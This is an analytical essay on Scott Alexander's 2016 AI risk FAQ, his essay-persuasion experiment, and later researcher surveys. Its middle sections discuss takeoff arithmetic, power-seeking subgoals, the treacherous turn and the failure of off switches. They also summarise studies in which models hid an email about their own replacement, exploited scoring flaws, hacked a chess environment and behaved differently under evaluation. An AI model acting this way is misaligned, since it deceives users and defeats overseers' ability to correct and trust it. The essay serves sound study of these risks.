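His other reason was that the artificial Einstein might study AI instead of physics and use each discovery to improve itself. He supposed that it starts on 1 January at a rate of forty breakthroughs a year, and that each one makes it 10% faster. By late on 29 March, he wrote, it would be making a breakthrough every second. The first wait is 365/40, or about 9.1 days, and every later wait is the one before it divided by 1.1, so the total is

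9.1 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.1 × 11 ≈ 100 days.

The rate of breakthroughs therefore becomes infinite around 10 April. On 29 March the machine would still be making only about one a day. If Alexander meant that each wait is 10% shorter than the last, the waits add up to 91 days and the date is about 1 April.

The twelve-day mistake doesn't harm his argument. He also called the loop "exponential", which understates how fast it grows. Exponential growth stays finite at every date, whereas his series fits infinitely many breakthroughs into 100 days, and he assumed that only a physical limit would stop it.

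The argument's weak point is its assumption that no breakthrough is harder than the one before. If each takes 5% more work than the last, the limit moves from 100 days to about 200. If each takes 10% more, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and the machine makes one breakthrough every nine days for ever. If each takes more than 10% more, the time between breakthroughs grows.

Bostrom's argument has the same weak point. He defined a machine's rate of improvement as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, concludes that human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within "minutes to years", a range that includes both the fast and the moderate takeoff of the FAQ. One premise is that recalcitrance will not grow much once the machine is doing most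 of the work on itself. That premise is false if good ideas become harder to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out how strong the loop is. They began with algorithmic efficiency, which is high when training a model to a given level takes little computing power. When it rises by 1%, the pace of further improvement changes by some percentage, which economists call an elasticity. Two effects add up to this figure:

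total elasticity = (effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of AI's abilities on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities)

If the total is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising even when nobody adds researchers or computers. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls. Alexander's machine has an elasticity of 2 because its speed counts twice: it makes breakthroughs in proportion to its speed, and each breakthrough raises that speed by a tenth. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the effect of past discoveries alone is well below 1, so AI's help with research would have to make up the difference.

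To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on general ability. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggested that the gain had been about 9% since the first coding agents. They called this calculation rough and found ample evidence that the figure had been rising, so they did not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Shortages of human judgement, data or computers for experiments could weaken the loop at any time.

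Alexander imagined a "critical mass", a level of ability beyond which any tiny improvement would set off the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the turning point depends on whether the feedback is stronger than the growing difficulty of research, and need not lie at any particular level of ability. The loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can stop again when research gets harder. Companies that share improvements can also set it off together when none could alone. In this model, the loop is harder to foresee than Alexander thought and less certain to continue to a physical limit. He has since described self-improvement as one of the biggest "blank spots" in his thinking, and said it could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical".

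### Absurd trends and a full planet

Alexander asked himself whether he was extrapolating an exponential trend too far, and answered with two trends that had sounded absurd but came true. He wrote that the world economy once took a thousand years to double and now takes about ten. But doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate.

His second trend was Moore's law. He wrote that starting with about 500 transistors on a chip in 1965 and doubling every eighteen months implied ten billion by 2015, which is what happened. But doubling every eighteen months would have produced more than five trillion, about 500 times too many. Ten billion fits a doubling about every two years. He was right that steep trends can continue for decades, but over that time a small error in the rate becomes very large.

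He also took Ng's joke about Mars literally. He supposed that Mars could hold ten billion people, that a colony of 100 doubled every twenty years, and that nobody worried until the planet was 75% full. Alexander calculated that the planet would reach that point after 458 years and be full after 464. The correct figures are about 523 and 532, which gives the Martians roughly eight years to solve the problem instead of six. His point still holds, because eight years is also far too short. But the Martians could see the problem coming by counting themselves, and nobody has a comparable count for AI. Martians who began to worry when the planet was 10% full would have 66 years.

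### Lions, caves and the twenty-first team

Alexander compared people with lions to argue that intelligence brings power. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than we are, yet we keep them in zoos and have driven them close to extinction. He thought superintelligences would be as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a village idiot, and he feared that they would therefore have the same kind of advantage over us.

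This doesn't follow from his own numbers. On the second scale, the idiot is ten points below Einstein, while a chimp is 38 points below the average person. A machine as far above the average person as that person is above a chimp would score 136. At two points a year, it would arrive in 2073, nineteen years after human-level AI. The FAQ's superintelligence takes only six years because Alexander defined it as a small step above human level, yet he made it seem overwhelming by treating that step as a huge one.

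Alexander suggested two ways a single machine could use its intelligence. It could manipulate people, as Hitler did with oratory, or perhaps stun them with "a weird pattern of buzzes and hums", an idea that one reader recognised from a 1966 *Doctor Who* story. It could also spread copies of itself to every computer in the world, including those that control nuclear weapons, and bargain for factories of its own. His example here was Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune from a single post on an internet forum. Alexander called Hitler and Nakamoto lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. But he had picked both for their success, and many gifted speakers and programmers have achieved little, so these two careers do not show that talent alone guarantees such results.

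Another reader objected that if a machine can hack into a nuclear base, so can a person, possibly with the help of AI, and that people are more likely to do it. That is a reason to secure the weapons, which would help against both, but it doesn't make the machine safe.

Alexander's answer to the suggestion to lock the machine away is better. A superintelligence in a sealed cave is useless unless people act on what it tells them, and if it gives them a cure for cancer, they will inject an unknown chemical into millions of patients. Even if the first twenty teams to build one keep theirs locked up, the twenty-first may be less careful. Only about ten years after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, ordinary laptops could play as well. This argument depends only on competition and falling costs, not on how clever the machine is.

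### Cancer, pi and the shared subgoals

These arguments matter only if the machine has a reason to harm people. Alexander's main example is a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer, which compares plans by how much cancer they remove, how quickly they work and how likely they are to succeed. Medicines do moderately well on all three. Launching every nuclear missile and killing everyone does better, because it reduces cancer to zero, takes very little time and is almost certain to work. The machine could choose this plan without being hostile to anyone, because its goal doesn't specify that the patients must survive.

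The doubter replies that a superintelligence would be too smart to misunderstand us so badly. Alexander agrees that it would know what we meant, but sees no reason why it should care. People know that evolution gave them the urge to have sex so that they would reproduce, and they use contraception anyway. The distinction between knowing what we meant and caring about it is the most important one in the FAQ, and much of the later evidence bears on it.

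His other example is calculating the digits of pi, where he called "find the first one hundred digits" a closed-ended goal and "find as many as you can within one year" an open-ended one. A machine with the open-ended goal might be able to find a trillion digits in the year on its own computer. If it spent a month taking over the TaihuLight supercomputer, it could still find more than 180 trillion in the remaining eleven months. Even if failure meant that people switched it off before it found any digits, the attempt would be worth making if the chance of success were above about 1 in 180. The machine could find still more digits by taking over more computers, or by controlling the people who build them.

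The calculation holds only if every further digit is worth as much as the first. A machine with a goal of 100 digits, or one whose goal gave less value to each extra digit, would not have this reason to gamble. Alexander drew this distinction but did not ask whether builders could avoid open-ended goals, which the commenter Adam had proposed the year before.

From Omohundro's drives he took three subgoals that almost any machine would share.

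- Self-preservation: a machine that no longer exists cannot calculate pi or cure anything.
- Goal stability: a machine is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody changes the goal.
- Power: almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

This reasoning applies to a machine that plans ahead to reach a goal. One reader compared the FAQ unfavourably with a later introduction whose author argued that intelligence does not automatically produce such agency, and that training has to develop it. Alexander now seems close to this view. In 2026 he attributed "Omohundro-style goals" to the training that makes AI systems better at pursuing tasks on their own. That makes the danger less inevitable, but companies have strong commercial reasons to train their systems this way.

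Current models show some evidence of such behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model manages a user's email. The model hid a message about a possible replacement for it more often than it hid ordinary messages. This looks like self-preservation. A model that has learned from human writing could also be copying how a threatened employee might behave, but the user misses the email either way.

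### Why the easy fixes might fail

Alexander spent the longest part of the FAQ on remedies. He answered "No" when asked whether people could turn the machine off once it started to misbehave. He argued that the pi machine would produce trillions of digits if it kept running and none if it stopped, so it would work hard to stay on. Kaj, a commenter on his 2015 post, had described building machines that tolerate correction as an open research problem. Alexander didn't mention this work or include it in his list of research questions, so a newcomer would think that an off switch couldn't be made to work.

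Testing a weaker machine first is unreliable because of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and Alexander added that a weaker machine also has fewer options. A human-level AI told to cure cancer can only do what people do, such as research. If it does research, it may have the right goals, it may be pretending, or it may be sincere now but turn to missiles once it has more options.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments that placed language models in text versions of small puzzle worlds, with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. In several of the worlds, models engaged in specification gaming, which means following the letter of their instructions but not the purpose. In the world that tests whether a model allows people to interrupt it, some behaviour earned a high hidden score only because the model had misunderstood its surroundings. A safe result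 can therefore also mean that the model was confused, and a more capable model might stop behaving safely without ever having pretended to be safe.

The FAQ argues that adding rules would not solve the problem either. If people order the machine to cure cancer without killing anyone, it could delete the rule. If they forbid it to delete the rule, it could build a copy of itself without the rule, or release a virus and argue that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule against causing any human to die would forbid a real cure, because out of a million people cured, one will probably go on to murder somebody.

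This argument is in some tension with goal stability. Alexander treated the rule as a constraint outside the machine's goal, which gives the machine a reason to look for loopholes. If keeping people alive is part of the goal, the machine has as much reason to protect that part as the rest. As he went on to say, the hard problem is giving the machine the right goal in the first place.

The last two remedies tell the machine to do what people want. A machine ordered to cure cancer the way its programmer would like could manipulate the programmer into wanting a nuclear war, and Alexander thought that any command to do what we want was "practically guaranteed to fail" in this way. He was less sure about a command to follow the wishes we have now, before anybody has tampered with our brains, and answered "Maybe." It could still contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice, and nobody knew how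 to turn it into code. Even if it worked perfectly, it could give the chief executive of Google control of the world.

Alexander therefore preferred a machine that "understands, agrees with, and deeply believes in human morality". It would not want to launch the missiles and would refuse if its owner told it to. It might also refuse to cure cancer because it thought global warming was more urgent, and he asked why anyone would need to command it. This gives up the control that all the other remedies were meant to preserve. He admitted that a single bug might be disastrous and that people disagree about morality, so a machine that suited the King of Saudi Arabia might not suit an average American.

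All these refutations assume a machine already strong enough to defeat the remedy. They show that no simple precaution can be relied on to hold a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but they leave open whether off switches, tests and rules are useful on weaker machines, where developers use them first, and whether what people learn there will be useful later.

### Machines that understand and cheat anyway

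Alexander wrote that a computer "follows instructions exactly as written", with no common sense. Today's language models don't behave like that. One reader of the FAQ argued that a model represents the meaning of a sentence as a point in a many-dimensional space, and that "cure cancer" should lie very far from "nuke humanity". Another replied that the old warnings assumed machines that learn only from rewards. People who tried to teach such a machine to cure cancer before it had learned any language might well get something like what Alexander described.

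He has largely accepted this. In 2026 he wrote that language models "seem surprisingly friendly and non-plotting", and that they seem to know the full complexity of human values, which people had once expected to be impossible to teach. He also thought one AI could use that knowledge to judge another's answers during training.

But a model can know what people want and still not do it, as his comparison with contraception had shown, and some current models do cheat knowingly. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites earlier results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that leading models exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. The models showed awareness that their users didn't intend this. Another group, Palisade Research, found that OpenAI's model o3 hacked its chess environment in 88% of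 runs against a stronger opponent. Older chat models did so only when someone nudged them.

These results support Alexander's claim that a machine can understand an instruction without being motivated by its purpose, though the scale is very different. The models tampered with tests and chess games, far more in some settings than in others. The same survey describes a benchmark on which the newest Claude models never cheated. Closing loopholes in that benchmark's environment cut cheating by 87.7%, so developers can reduce cheating by ordinary engineering. Alexander would answer that a superintelligence will find loopholes its makers missed, and that a low score may not mean much if a model notices that it is being tested. *Every Model Cheats* also cautions that models may change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

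His own estimates have become less gloomy than the FAQ. He thought there was a 50% chance that the first AI systems people no longer had a plausible chance of stopping would want to eliminate humanity, if companies cared about safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives require. Given the efforts companies were actually making, he put the chance at 20%. That is still an extraordinary risk, but much lower than "practically guaranteed to fail" implies.

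### Philosophy with a deadline

The FAQ ends with a request for research, under a phrase of Bostrom's, "philosophy with a deadline". Alexander listed four questions:

1. How can a machine prove that it will keep its goals when it rewrites itself?
2. How can a program prove statements about itself at all?
3. How can people train a machine with rewards without teaching it to seize the reward?
4. How can a machine learn human values, as distinct from the preferences or commands of one person?

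Scott Alexander counted three organisations working full-time on the risks of superintelligence, with a few dozen researchers and a few million dollars between them. He wrote that little would have been lost if superintelligence turned out to be centuries away. This argument is fair for a field that small, but it gets weaker as the field grows.

The first two questions apply best to a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own code and checking the result with formal logic. Companies improve today's models mostly by training new ones, and nobody has proved what goals a trained network has. The last two questions have become routine practical problems for developers.

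Alexander's deadline has also changed. In 2016 he thought people had to finish the work before superintelligence arrived. Ten years later he hoped that AI systems no smarter than the best human researchers would do most of it, with millions of them running for what would feel to them like centuries. The plan works only if these systems arrive well before systems that nobody can stop, and if they don't deliberately do the research badly. A takeoff of days or weeks would leave them almost no time, so his hopes now depend on the slower progress he called ridiculous in the FAQ.

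## The experiment on which essays persuade readers

On 22 September 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander asked his readers to take part in a test of how well essays on AI risk persuade people. Plenty of these essays already existed, and he wanted to find out whether any was better than his own FAQ for newcomers before he promoted it. He was also curious whether persuasive essays work at all, and whether anyone can measure their effect. He welcomed everyone, especially people who thought the subject was stupid or didn't care about it.

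Alexander reported the outcome a month later in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. After reading an essay, people were about half a point more concerned about AI risk on a ten-point scale, and most of the increase remained after a month. Alexander had tested his own writing against rival essays and a placebo, which few advocates do, and he ended by recommending a rival's essay. But the half-point increase does not measure the effect of the essays, and most participants were not the newcomers he had written for.

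### How the experiment worked

Each reader got one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date:

- 0 or 1: "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence", from Tim Urban's popular blog Wait But Why.
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own FAQ.
- 4 or 5: "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", by Lyle Cantor.
- 6 or 7: "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", by Michael Cohen.
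- 8 or 9: "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation", by the physicist Sean Carroll.

Carroll's essay is about whether our universe is a computer simulation and has nothing to do with AI risk. Alexander included it as a placebo, so that one group would read an online essay and answer the same questions but presumably not change their minds about AI.

Birth dates have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so the five groups should have been alike at the start. The method is a little weaker than random assignment by computer, because readers sorted themselves and could open the other essays. Cadie, a member of the control group, suspected the truth and decided not to look at the other essays for fear of spoiling the results.

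Alexander posted all five essays on his site without naming their authors. Afterwards, 67% of readers said they had no idea who had written the essay they read, 23% had a vague guess, and about 10% were fairly sure. He had told people to stop reading whenever they liked, because holding a reader's attention is part of what makes an essay persuasive. Even so, 70% said they had finished, and another 22% said they had read at least half.

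Alexander chose his main question, "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", in advance so that he couldn't pick whichever answer had changed most afterwards. About half of the participants also took a pre-test with the same questions before reading anything. The rest did not, because people who have just written down a number may stick to it, or may raise it to please the person asking, which psychologists call a demand effect.

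Alexander concluded that the pre-test had made little difference, because people who took it "changed in the same ways" as people who didn't. People who skipped it had no earlier answers to compare, so he presumably meant that the two halves ended up with similar answers. He then combined the two halves.

### What readers thought before and after

Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. After reading, all five groups averaged between 5 and 6. The post gives the exact group averages only in charts, and Alexander warned that he had cut off the bottom of the vertical axis, which makes small differences look large. The four essays on AI risk did not differ significantly from one another, but together they differed significantly from the control, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big.

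He also asked five narrower questions, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
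| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the changes except the zero were statistically significant. Alexander treated the questions as steps in an argument and found two weak ones, that human-level AI will arrive this century and that superintelligence will follow within a year. He thought this was "kind of encouraging", because the argument strictly needs neither. The claim that superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't need them, but the FAQ's case for making the risk an urgent priority depends on a fast takeoff. Readers gave that step the lowest score both before and after reading.

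The scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them does not give the probability that every step in the argument is true. The scale ran from 1 ("Very unlikely") to 10 ("Very likely"). A commenter called switchnode found that 15 to 20% of people had chosen 1 or 10 on several of the questions, and pointed out that a 1 might mean 6% or 0.01%. Believing that the danger is likely is also different from being concerned about it. Another commenter found four people who gave a 10 to human-level AI arriving this century, to it being hostile and to it winning, but only a 1 or 2 for their own concern. They may have expected cleverer people to deal with it.

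Alexander had expected essays that focused on one step of the argument to change readers' views most on that step, but he found little sign of this. He suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers, though the results were too noisy to tell. If he was right, readers were changing their general attitude to AI risk more than evaluating each step of the argument.

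### How much of the rise came from the essays

The control group shows how much people's answers would have risen anyway. Its members did not read an essay on AI risk, but they had thought about hostile superintelligence for long enough to answer questions about it, knew whose blog they were on, and in many cases had to answer twice, any of which could have raised their answers. The effect of the essays is therefore the difference between their readers' answers and the control group's, which is a different quantity from Alexander's half-point.

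Some algebra shows how different it could be. Suppose the five groups were the same size, the half-point is an average over all of them, and the control group rose by *c* points. Then

effect of the essays = (0.5 − *c*) / 0.8.

If the control group's average did not change, the effect was about 0.6 points, slightly more than the average rise. If the control group's average rose by a quarter of a point, the effect was about 0.3 points. The effect was probably not much smaller than 0.2 points, because it would not then have been statistically significant. That lower limit assumes that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is plausible on a ten-point scale.

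A commenter called PedroS worked out from the published data how many readers of each essay had moved in each direction.

| Essay | Less persuaded | No change | More persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait But Why | 7.2% | 29.3% | 63.5% |
| Alexander's FAQ | 4.5% | 32.1% | 63.4% |
| Cantor | 4.5% | 33.6% | 61.9% |
| Cohen | 4.3% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 5.5% | 44.1% | 50.4% |

Half of the people who read the placebo essay, which was about simulated universes, became more persuaded of AI risk. Among readers of the other four essays, the average share was 63%, so those essays persuaded about 13 more readers in a hundred than the placebo did. The 63% figure alone would make their effect seem about five times as large.

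PedroS did not explain his method, and he may have counted answers to more than the main question. If about 61% of all readers had raised their concern by at least one point and 5% had lowered it, nearly every rise would have to be exactly one point for the average change to be as low as 0.5, but Alexander mentions readers who rose by three points or more. The comparison between the groups is still useful, because PedroS presumably counted each group in the same way.

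The questions themselves may have made the danger feel more real, which would explain why so many control readers changed their answers. A reader called Salem thought this explained the whole experiment, because if every essay has the same effect whatever it argues, perhaps people are merely being reminded that AI risk exists. The questions alone can't explain the gap between the control group and the other readers, since both groups answered them. But reading thousands of words about AI risk is a much stronger reminder than answering a few questions, so some of the gap could still come from attention rather than argument. Another commenter, Thecommexokid, wanted a group that answered the questions without reading anything, which would have shown how far people's answers drift by themselves.

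### Politeness and the missing third

A commenter, suntzuanime, raised the most serious objection. He pointed out that participants could tell the control essay from the others, so someone who had just read a long case for worrying about AI might say "yeah I guess" to be polite. He asked whether the result would hold up if "someone less beloved than you" ran the test. Another reader, sconn, then admitted feeling obliged to show some increase to avoid looking impervious to argument.

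Alexander replied that many people had not recognised the control, since he kept getting comments from readers who could not see what their essay had to do with AI risk. This doesn't answer the objection, because the comparison is fair only if both groups felt the same pressure to become more worried. The comments suggest that they did not, since a reader puzzled by an essay on simulations feels no such pressure, while a reader of the FAQ knows what its author hopes for.

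Some control readers may even have moved the other way. One wrote that Carroll had given her a new argument, that people might be unable to simulate human-level intelligence, and that it had probably lowered one of her answers slightly. Another wondered whether, if this was one of the best essays on AI risk, there were few good arguments for it. A third realized immediately that he had the placebo and repeated his pre-test answers from memory. These reactions would widen the gap between the groups even if the essays on AI risk persuaded no one. An essay about AI that did not mention its dangers would have been a better placebo.

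The follow-up is some evidence that readers weren't just being polite, because a wish to be agreeable should fade once the essay is no longer in front of them. Alexander told a commenter that average concern had risen by about 0.5 points and then fallen by about 0.2, and he wrote in the post that about two-thirds of the effect remained. He hoped to repeat the survey in a year, when he expected people to have forgotten which essay they had read, though two readers told him they would remember.

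By a commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second, a loss of about 35%. The commenter suspected that people who disliked the subject had stayed away, and that this might explain the whole rise. Alexander correctly replied that it could not, because the first survey included both the pre-test and the post-test. The loss matters more for the claim that the effect lasted. If people persuaded by an essay were more likely to return than people annoyed by it, the average a month later would be too high. Some people missed the second survey for other reasons, including one reader who said he didn't visit the blog often. Alexander did not say how many people each group lost, a figure that would settle the question.

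### An audience that already knew the arguments

The experiment was meant to find the best essay for newcomers, but hardly any newcomers took part. Only about 2% of participants had never heard of the debate, or around 70 people, about 14 for each essay. Another 38% had "a little familiarity" with it, and 60% knew it at least pretty well. One commenter thought this had put the FAQ at a disadvantage, because most of the blog's readers had already seen its arguments, while Wait But Why's treatment was fresher.

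Alexander looked separately at the participants who had only a little familiarity with the subject. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, which he thought was not very different from the overall average of 0.5, given the smaller sample. But that average includes the same people. If concern rose by 0.8 among 38% of participants and the overall average was 0.5, it rose by only about 0.3 among the other 62%. The less informed readers moved more than twice as far as the others, so Alexander probably underrated the difference. The essays may work better on people who know little about the subject than the overall average suggests.

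On the other hand, Slate Star Codex readers may have been easier to persuade than most people, because they liked long arguments and trusted Scott Alexander, who was asking the questions. Many also believed in changing their minds when someone makes a good case. Newcomers elsewhere might be easier to persuade because the ideas are new to them, or harder because they would stop reading early, and we can't tell which from this sample.

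The experiment is also a poor guide to which essay is best. With about 725 people in each group, and the same assumption about the spread of answers, Alexander could reliably tell two essays apart only if their effects differed by at least about a quarter of a point. If the typical effect was only 0.3 or 0.4 points, one essay could have been nearly twice as persuasive as another without his noticing. He found no evidence that the essays differed, which is much weaker than evidence that they were equally good.

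Alexander chose Wait But Why anyway, though he admitted that he might be "overinterpreting noise". His own FAQ had produced fewer jumps of three points or more, the effect of Cantor's essay had not lasted well, and some readers had told him that Cohen's repelled them. But plenty of commenters had complained about Wait But Why as well, and one criticised its graphs of human progress for having no units. By PedroS's count, it also turned the largest share of readers against the idea, 7.2% compared with about 4.5% for the other three. With about 360 pre-tested readers for each essay, that is a difference of about ten people, which is no firmer a basis for choosing an essay than Alexander's reasons were.

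### Whether famous names help

In both his 2015 list and the opening of the FAQ, Alexander assumed that readers would take AI risk more seriously once they knew which eminent people did. The experiment seems at first to be relevant to this assumption, because Cantor's essay named two of those people in its title and lost more of its effect over the month than any other essay.

Rebecca Friedman, one of the readers of Cantor's essay, told him that it felt too much like an argument from authority. She wrote that any field has enough important people that an outsider can't tell whether an author is cherry-picking, and that she preferred to see the reasoning, where she could more easily spot a mistake. Alexander had made the same complaint about Naam and Sofge. But Friedman stopped reading for a different reason, which was that Cantor told her what she was probably thinking about a machine that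 makes paperclips and got it wrong.

Other readers disliked the essay for its academic style, though some liked it for the same reason. Cantor said he had wanted to avoid making people ask "are you, like, a crazy person", and one commenter said the sober tone had worked for him. Cantor also noted that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others. Any of these features, or chance, could explain why its effect faded.

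Alexander thought Cantor's essay had done worse than the others by chance. He also wrote that every essay group was still significantly above the control group after a month. A reader called Sonata Green noticed that on the chart Cantor's group was closer to the control group than to the other essay groups, and asked how the smaller gap could be real while the larger one was noise. This is a good question, because the groups were presumably of similar size. The best defence of Alexander is that one of four essays is bound to do worst, and that he singled out Cantor's only after seeing the results. A fair test has to allow for this, but he did not report one.

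None of the five groups isolated the effect of citing famous people. The FAQ also cited some near its start, so it didn't present the argument without authorities, and removing the authors' names left those citations in place. To learn whether such names help persuade readers, Alexander would have needed two copies of one essay, one with the list of worried experts and one without it. The experiment also can't show whether his 2015 list persuaded anyone, because none of its participants read that list.

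### Trying to persuade researchers

Researchers later tested how to reach the people whose opinions Alexander had been collecting. In early 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine learning conferences and asked to interview them. The invitation did not mention risk, to avoid attracting only people who were already worried. In a talk about the interviews, Gates (2022) described conversations of 40 to 60 minutes in which researchers heard the main arguments for existential risk and responded to them. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the usual name for goal alignment.

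The commenter who felt obliged to raise their score in 2016 also wondered whether a conversation addressing a person's own objections would work better than an essay. Gates's interviews were conversations of this kind. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% reported five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This figure is not comparable to the essays' effect of half a point out of ten, because Gates had no control group, the researchers judged for themselves whether they had changed, and their beliefs could have changed without their becoming more worried.

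Later that year Gates and Collin Burns asked machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* reports that 28 to 30 researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Jacob Steinhardt's posts "More Is Different for AI" came first and Gates's talk second. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Alexander had quoted in his list, came fifth. Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI that seeks power came last, though it was popular among people already concerned about the risk.

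The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces written by and for people in their own field. They consistently wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The FAQ has a good deal of philosophy and almost no empirical evidence about AI systems, but the ratings didn't measure persuasion, so they don't show that it would fail to persuade researchers.

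But a commenter pointed out that they measure something else. Steinhardt's posts say little about AI risk, and an article on another subject could have won. Another commenter suggested asking people how much each text had changed their minds. The difference mattered in Alexander's experiment. His readers argued fiercely about which essays were any good, but by PedroS's count each of the four persuaded between 62% and 64% of its readers.

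The same discussion, in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, included the best proposal for testing whether an author's status affects how readers judge an argument. A reader suspected that people call a claim deep or speculative depending on whether they respect the person making it. He suggested showing researchers the same articles with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but said they would probably not have the time, money or access to researchers to test it. Gates's talk is slight evidence against the reader's suspicion, because it came second although its author was not an AI researcher.

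Severin Field did run a randomised test on experts, as part of the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He gave each participant one of four texts: the same essay by Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, including "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Russell's essay got the best reception, but none of the texts changed opinions significantly.

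Field took this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. His sample was too small to support that. Of 111 participants, 87 continued after the reading, which leaves about 22 for each text. Given how widely the answers varied, a comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 points or more on his five-point scale. An effect the size of Alexander's would be about 0.2 points, so Field's test would almost certainly have missed it.

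*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment designed mainly to test whether people think differently about AI when a text describes it as if it were human. Participants take a survey, read a packet of texts and take the survey again. One of the packets contains openly risk-oriented material so that, if the experiment finds no effect from human-like descriptions, the researchers can tell whether a single reading session produces a detectable shift at all.

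### Trying to persuade the public

A much larger change followed a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known less about the subject changed their views more, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and change. This is consistent with the less obvious difference in Alexander's figures.

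The Harvard survey had no control group, and half of Alexander's control group changed their answers too, so some of the 20 points may come from politeness to the speakers or from having spent an evening on the subject. The paper argues that people actually revised their beliefs, because those who raised their estimates more also tended to become more confident. But people who wanted to agree with the speakers might well have raised both their estimates and their stated confidence. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, and at least half of them began by putting the danger at 50% or more, so the result is weak evidence about people who would not have attended.

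Critics such as Cegłowski worry instead that such messages may work and draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this by exposing people to stories about existential risk. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), participants became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. Individual readers, at least, seem able to worry about both. The same review points out that this leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are more limited.

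## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and the blog's reading of it

Alexander's list could not show how common worry about AI was among researchers, and Etzioni had not asked about worry in his poll. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) provided a much better count in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 answered questions about when AI would outperform people and whether the result would be good or bad. Alexander (2017) discussed the results in *SSC Journal Club* on 8 June 2017. He had been waiting for a successor to the survey by Müller and Bostrom, which he had relied on in 2015.

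### The two samples

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent their questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. In this table, the dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are means.

| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI | Superintelligence within two years of it | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
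| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 18% |

Participants in the conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted gave 115 of the 170 answers, and they knew who was asking. They were also much more worried than the other two groups, so the overall figure of 18% depends heavily on whom Müller and Bostrom invited. Alexander attributed both kinds of conference to "wackier subbranches of AI research", which is unfair to the philosophers. Many of them doubted that AI would progress easily, and one of their keynote speakers was Dreyfus, a famous critic of the field.

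Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They kept the subject of the survey out of the invitation and paid people to take part, and 21% replied. This is a fairer sample of the field than Alexander's 2015 list, which he had picked for prestige, but the experts in it are less eminent. The median career among respondents was six years, and the researchers who did not reply had 65% more citations on average. Grace and colleagues called the differences between the two groups small and found that neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates people gave, but they published no such check for the answers about risk.

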